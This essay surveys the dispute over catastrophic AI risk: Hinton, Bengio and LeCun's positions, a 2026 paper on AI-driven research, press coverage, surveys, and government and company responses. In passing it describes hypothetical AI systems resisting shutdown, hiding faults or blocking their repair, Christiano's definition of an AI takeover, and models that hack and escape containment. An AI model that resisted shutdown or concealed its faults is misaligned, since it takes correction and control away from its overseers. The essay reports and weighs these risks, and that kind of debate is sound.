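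They fear three consequences. Dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can prepare for them. A new virus, for example, spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer a vaccine. People could also lose the knowledge and opportunity to oversee research they no longer do, and a faulty system could pass its faults on to its successors. Finally, a company or state could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first.

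Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the paper on 28 September. The authors want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, placing independent auditors inside some companies, and limiting how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, but they do not ask for a ban. They warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favourite. Hinton and Bengio had asked for a ban a year earlier, and the milder demands in this paper may explain why people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could sign it.

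In Seoul two weeks later, LeCun rejected the paper's central possibility, though he did not address the paper itself. He said AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. If he is right about language models, they will run into research tasks they cannot do, and people will remain the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues admit they have no data on which tasks those might be.

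### What the disagreement turns on

LeCun is calm about the risk even though, according to dig.watch, he thinks human-level AI is possible within 5 to 10 years, through designs other than language models. Hinton's range in 2025 was 5 to 20 years. They disagree about which technology will produce human-level AI and how abruptly it will arrive, and that matters for the 2026 paper, but LeCun would expect a good outcome even on Hinton's schedule.

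Hinton, Bengio and LeCun also disagree less about goals than they seem to. LeCun grants that a machine given a carelessly chosen goal might resist being switched off. He wants to build systems that plan and act, which makes his design more of an agent than Bengio's. Hinton expects companies to build agents whatever anyone says, so he looks for a way to make those agents care about people. Bengio hopes that systems without goals can do much of the useful work and monitor the systems that have them. None of the three thinks that today's language models are the right design for a safe and very intelligent machine.

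They differ most in how much they trust engineering. LeCun expects developers to find faults, fix them and write better standards, as they have with other machines, and he thinks they will have time because progress is gradual. Hinton and Bengio think a sufficiently capable system might hide its faults or prevent their repair, so people would have to get the design right before the first serious failure. They also doubt that competing companies will take enough care.

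So far people have noticed the failures and closed the gaps, which fits LeCun's pattern. But the failures happened at companies with strong reasons to avoid them, and in systems much less capable than the ones at issue. LeCun's design might do better. If outsiders tried hard to make one of his planners break its guardrails and could not, that would be better evidence than another exchange of opinions.

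## How the warnings were received

Most people who have heard of the dispute over AI risk know it from news reports, usually about Hinton. Journalists have mostly reported his statements accurately. Most of the errors are in headlines, which tend to make him sound more certain or more alarmed than he was.

### The press

Within days, outlets in many countries reported on Hinton's *Guardian* interview of 3 November 2026, in which he said that people might have been better off never developing AI. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* quoted the sentence in full. Of eight reports in five languages, seven kept his uncertainty in the text, including Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* in Romanian and reports by Kommersant in Russian and iefimerida in Greek. NDTV omitted it, and Tom's Guide omitted it only from its headline.

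Other coverage shows the same mismatch between headline and text. In January 2026, The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* said in its headline that Hinton "now regrets his life's work", then reported that he does not regret his role and would make the same decisions again. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report on the *Guardian* interview, changed Hinton's "later this year or next year" to "within 14 months". The arithmetic is right, but the number is more precise than what he said.

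Some outlets also gave Hinton too much credit. Știrile ProTV reported that he formulated the concept of the neural network in the 1970s, about thirty years after McCulloch and Pitts described networks of artificial neurons. iefimerida made the same mistake in nearly the same words. Both also wrote that he has worked on AI for about 44 years, which would mean he started in 1982, after he had supposedly formulated the concept. Two newsrooms are unlikely to have made both errors independently, so they probably copied a common source.

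The most serious mix-up concerned Paul Christiano's three-year warning at the Toronto lectures named after Hinton. The organiser's page, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026), shows that Hinton was only the host. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone trying to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

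NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) attributed this warning to "the father of AI" in its headline and to Christiano in its text. *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years*, on the aggregator Head Topics, named Hinton and changed the takeover to extinction. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, combined the two men's forecasts. Other coverage kept the forecasts separate. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credited Christiano, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, attributed the alarm to the lectures.

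Christiano's and Hinton's estimates differ a great deal. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), Christiano said in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years was 15 per cent. In Toronto he said it would be something like a coin flip if the laboratories built as fast as they could. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be only 1 or 2 per cent over three years. Loss of control and extinction are different events, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but anyone who mistakes Christiano's estimate for Hinton's will think Hinton far more pessimistic than he has said he is.

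The nickname "godfather of AI" makes such headlines easy to write. In March 2019, the technology site The Verge called all three winners of the Turing Award "godfathers of AI". On the day Hinton's departure from Google became public, Fortune wrote that people often called him "the Godfather of A.I.". A week later, Fortune (2023) explained that he had earned the title by studying neural networks for decades before they became popular.

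There is a fair reason for the nickname "godfather of AI", but the singular leaves out LeCun, who has an equal claim to it and the opposite opinion of the danger. The Turkish broadcaster NTV calls Hinton the "father" of AI, which implies that he created it. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes the story of how he became the godfather as having reached "mythic status", but also suggests that AI as we know it might not exist without him. Hinton himself estimates that without him it would have arrived a week or two later.

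### The charge of distraction

Researchers who study the social effects of AI had a different complaint. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter in March 2023. Two years earlier they had published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs and biases of large language models. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's AI ethics team, and both lost their jobs during the dispute over the paper, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

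Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was about imaginary powerful minds, while people and companies were already doing harm with existing systems. They cited exploited workers, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later added wrongful arrests and fake pornography. In their view, talk of extinction drew attention away from these harms and helped the companies by making their products seem more powerful and placing the danger in the future.

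Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, had helped organise protests at Google while she worked there. In May 2023 she criticised Hinton's timing, telling *Fast Company* that he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" and had not shown up when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks much earlier in their careers.

When CNN had asked Hinton about this a few days before, he said these researchers' concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. That August he told *Rolling Stone* that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that he still thought being replaced by digital intelligence was the greater threat.

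Whittaker's complaint is a fair judgement of Hinton's conduct, because he was a senior figure at Google and its treatment of its ethics researchers was public knowledge. But the timing of his concern has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control. Hinton's answer ranks a possible takeover above present harms that are certain, which makes sense only if a takeover is likely enough. He assumes this without showing it, and his critics doubt it.

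Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias or misinformation, or about its benefits. All then answered questions about how much various dangers worried them.

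Reading about catastrophes such as extinction made people more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms. These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention to divide among risks.

The experiments measured what people reported just after reading a few headlines. They did not test the effects of years of coverage, or how editors, donors and ministers divide their time, where limited attention is more likely to matter. At the end of 2023 the analyst Erich Grunewald compared new policies, internet searches, social media followers and funding before and after talk of extinction became common, and found no sign that it had distracted from work on present harms. His comparison can't show how much attention that work would have received otherwise.

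The critics' best evidence is the agenda of the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Before it began, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics signed a letter to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it concentrated on the remote risks of the most advanced models and left out the workers and communities whom AI was already affecting. Because the summit lasted only two days, time spent on one set of problems left less for the other, whereas a newspaper reader can be concerned about both.

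Hinton's interviews also cover nearer-term harms, so they are a poor example of warnings that distract from them. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying that people misusing AI accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks". He told the *Financial Times* that AI would make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and he blamed the capitalist system. In the *Guardian* interview, he described a society torn apart by unemployment and inequality as one way of failing to manage AI. Headlines have mostly left these remarks out.

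### Other AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers found that many share some of Hinton's worry. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Hinton's range is therefore above the median but well within the spread of opinion in his field.

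An earlier survey by the same group can serve as a comparison. Its 738 respondents answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Hinton changed his mind.

| | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Even chance of machines doing every task better than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Respondents who wanted more safety research | 69 per cent | 70 per cent |

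In 2016 only 49 per cent of the researchers surveyed wanted more safety research, so the biggest shift in opinion about safety came before the warnings of 2023. Between the last two surveys, researchers moved their forecasts for the arrival of capable machines forward by thirteen years, but their median estimate of the danger stayed the same. These figures provide no evidence that Hinton persuaded many colleagues in those months.

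The estimates are also shaky. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The median estimate was 10 per cent for extinction caused by a failure to control AI, twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. Both can't be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and evidently few had a settled estimate.

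In a smaller study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of the arguments. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's claim that control helps with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it.

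Since the Hugging Face attack, more researchers have been willing to sign specific demands. Constantin reports that about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed the October 2026 letter on AI models that can hack. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing such models and to record containment failures. The signatures show that Hinton has support, but not what share of the field agrees with him.

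### What governments did

Many politicians have mentioned the warnings, but it is hard to find decisions that resulted from them. In October 2023 Fortune wrote that major governments appeared to have heard Hinton and others "loud and clear", and gave the coming British summit as its example. The timing fits, since Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, about a week after Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the statement on extinction. He had responded to the statement by saying that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". But he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and hosting a summit in Britain had obvious political attractions.

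The pause letter, which Bengio signed and Hinton did not, is a clearer case of influence. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They thought parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules for general-purpose AI models. The law passed in 2024 contains such rules, with extra duties for the largest models. EU governments had begun discussing these models before the letter appeared, so it probably added urgency to that work.

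In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In the United States, Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and President Joe Biden signed an order in October that required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The influence of a film on Biden is better documented than that of the warnings. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

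The most direct test of Hinton and Bengio's warnings came in California in 2024, when both publicly supported SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and made them liable if they did not. LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked Li and other experts for advice. A milder law that drew on their advice followed in 2025. It gave Hinton and Bengio some of what they wanted by requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

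Governments that consult researchers do not always follow their advice. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Britain has not introduced one. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a briefing for senators led by Bernie Sanders, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). Sanders sits as an independent and votes with the Democrats, who were not in power.

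The Trump administration refused what the researchers asked for. That month, Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He also held that the AI industry could police itself. Hinton replied that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to police themselves too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets.

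Trump rejected the policy proposed in the warnings but adopted one of their terms. He wanted AI to be called "superintelligence". Hinton objected that the term already had a clear meaning, smarter than people, and that renaming a machine does not make it smarter.

European leaders were more receptive. Hinton spoke to them in Dublin on 13 November, during what NTV reported was their first discussion of AI as a strategic subject of its own. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also took part, and the leaders talked about building European models and depending less on foreign ones. António Costa, president of the European Council, said they would return to AI on 5 February 2027. The meeting shows that Hinton can reach heads of government, but they also had an economic reason to meet, which favours faster development.

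### What companies said and did

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia earns its money from the chips that AI laboratories buy, attacked the warnings more bluntly than any other company head. In the September interview, he said that he liked Hinton but hated his predictions, Ajker Patrika reports in Bengali. He argued that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it, and that spreading fear does society no good. Yet he also said in the interview that laboratories that lack control of their systems should not release them, according to Constantin. That is close to Hinton's demand for proof of safety, except that Hinton wants an independent authority to decide whether a company has control.

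Știrile ProTV quotes Sam Altman as saying in September that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing because it understood the scale of its responsibility. OpenAI had already broken a similar promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, with a team co-led by Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, when its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get computing power.

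Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with much of the warning. Mediafax reports that in September he called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and said Anthropic would take the first of three steps even if nobody else did. Hinton can't claim much credit for Amodei's concern, because Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, when Hinton thought the problem was remote.

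The warnings did not deter investors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, Kennedy remarked that buyers could not say the company's head had failed to warn them, since he had talked openly about AI wiping out humanity.

### The public

Many Americans were worried about AI before Hinton spoke out. In January 2023 a Monmouth University poll found that 55 per cent were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44 per cent in 2015. Hinton was still at Google then, and ChatGPT had been public for two months.

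The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 per cent |
| December 2022 | 38 per cent |
| August 2023 | 52 per cent |
| August 2024 | 51 per cent |
| June 2025 | 50 per cent |

Almost all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. Hinton left Google in that period, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. But millions of people also first used ChatGPT then, and newspapers began to discuss which jobs it might replace. The poll can't separate these causes, and its question is about daily life, so many respondents may have been thinking of work, privacy or fake pictures. Concern also stopped rising after August 2023, although Hinton continued to give warnings.

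Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, their experiments show that warnings of catastrophe can increase people's fear of it. How much of the rise in 2023 came from such warnings remains unknown.

Pew found in 2024 that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed, but only 17 per cent of the general public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The public is therefore closer to Hinton's outlook than most specialists are, though often for other reasons. Tom's Guide presents his views as in line with those of American voters and mentions 37 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres and one to allow their continued expansion. But voters can object to a data centre's noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills without fearing a superintelligence.

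### Whether building a method qualifies someone to forecast its effects

Many reports treat Hinton's scientific record as a reason to believe his forecasts. The presenter of WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) told him that understanding his work would help listeners take his predictions with "much greater seriousness". The philosopher Douglas Walton suggested that anyone relying on an expert should ask, among other things, whether the expertise is in the right field, whether other experts agree and what evidence supports the claim.

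At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run over the edge of a cliff but has not yet looked down.

The ten years are now over. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned about $520,000, roughly 48 per cent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's prediction.

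He was partly right. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women, published in 2023, doctors using AI found slightly more cancers than the usual two doctors reading every image, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. But most medical AI programs perform one narrow task, and many do worse on images from hospitals outside their training data. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients. When scans become quicker to read, doctors may order more of them.

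In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and he thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing. That is a reasonable defence of his view of the technology, but not of his advice about training, which depended on how hospitals work.

The strongest point in Hinton's favour is that he had confidence in neural networks early, held to that view for decades, and was right. He told WBUR that most people in AI had thought it was nonsense to start a network with random connection strengths and expect it to learn complicated things. They believed that a great deal had to be built in, and that logic was the right model for intelligence.

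Hinton did not foresee when the method would succeed, or what it would lead to. TechRadar quotes him as saying in 2025 that "10 years ago I didn't believe we'd get here". Robert Wright, writing in Fortune, doubts that even Hinton had the whole picture in 1983, since his approach only vaguely implied the power of today's language models. Hinton's forecast for when AI would replace radiologists was too early, and his forecast for when it would match human intelligence was too late, so nobody can correct his present forecasts simply by adding or subtracting a few years.

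Forecasting is also a separate skill from subject expertise, though it has not worked well for AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 political and economic experts for about twenty years and found that their predictions were on average little better than chance, and that the famous ones did somewhat worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI specialists.

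The same forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the specialists a little less. This is some reason to listen to experts such as Hinton about what AI will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to listen to them about whether people will keep control of AI, which also depends on how companies and governments behave.

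Other experts also disagree with one another. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) set Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years beside LeCun's opinion that AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". Bengio sides with Hinton, and Hopfield partly does, but a majority among four laureates is not much evidence. The gap between Hinton and LeCun shows that winning a prize for work on neural networks does not make someone a reliable judge of AI risk.

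Hinton's defenders can answer that people can judge the arguments without relying on his reputation. Anyone can check that copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weights. Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off, would be just as good an example if an unknown student had invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor have replied to such arguments without having to judge how great a scientist Hinton is.

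The reply works for the arguments but not for the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent, because anyone who adopts that range is trusting Hinton's judgement. Common Dreams reports that he told the *Guardian* "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", which suggests that he does not regard them as measurements. Huang can reject the figure without answering the arguments, but to reject the risk he would have to show where the argument about the coffee robot fails, or why companies will always prevent such a machine from acting on its goal.
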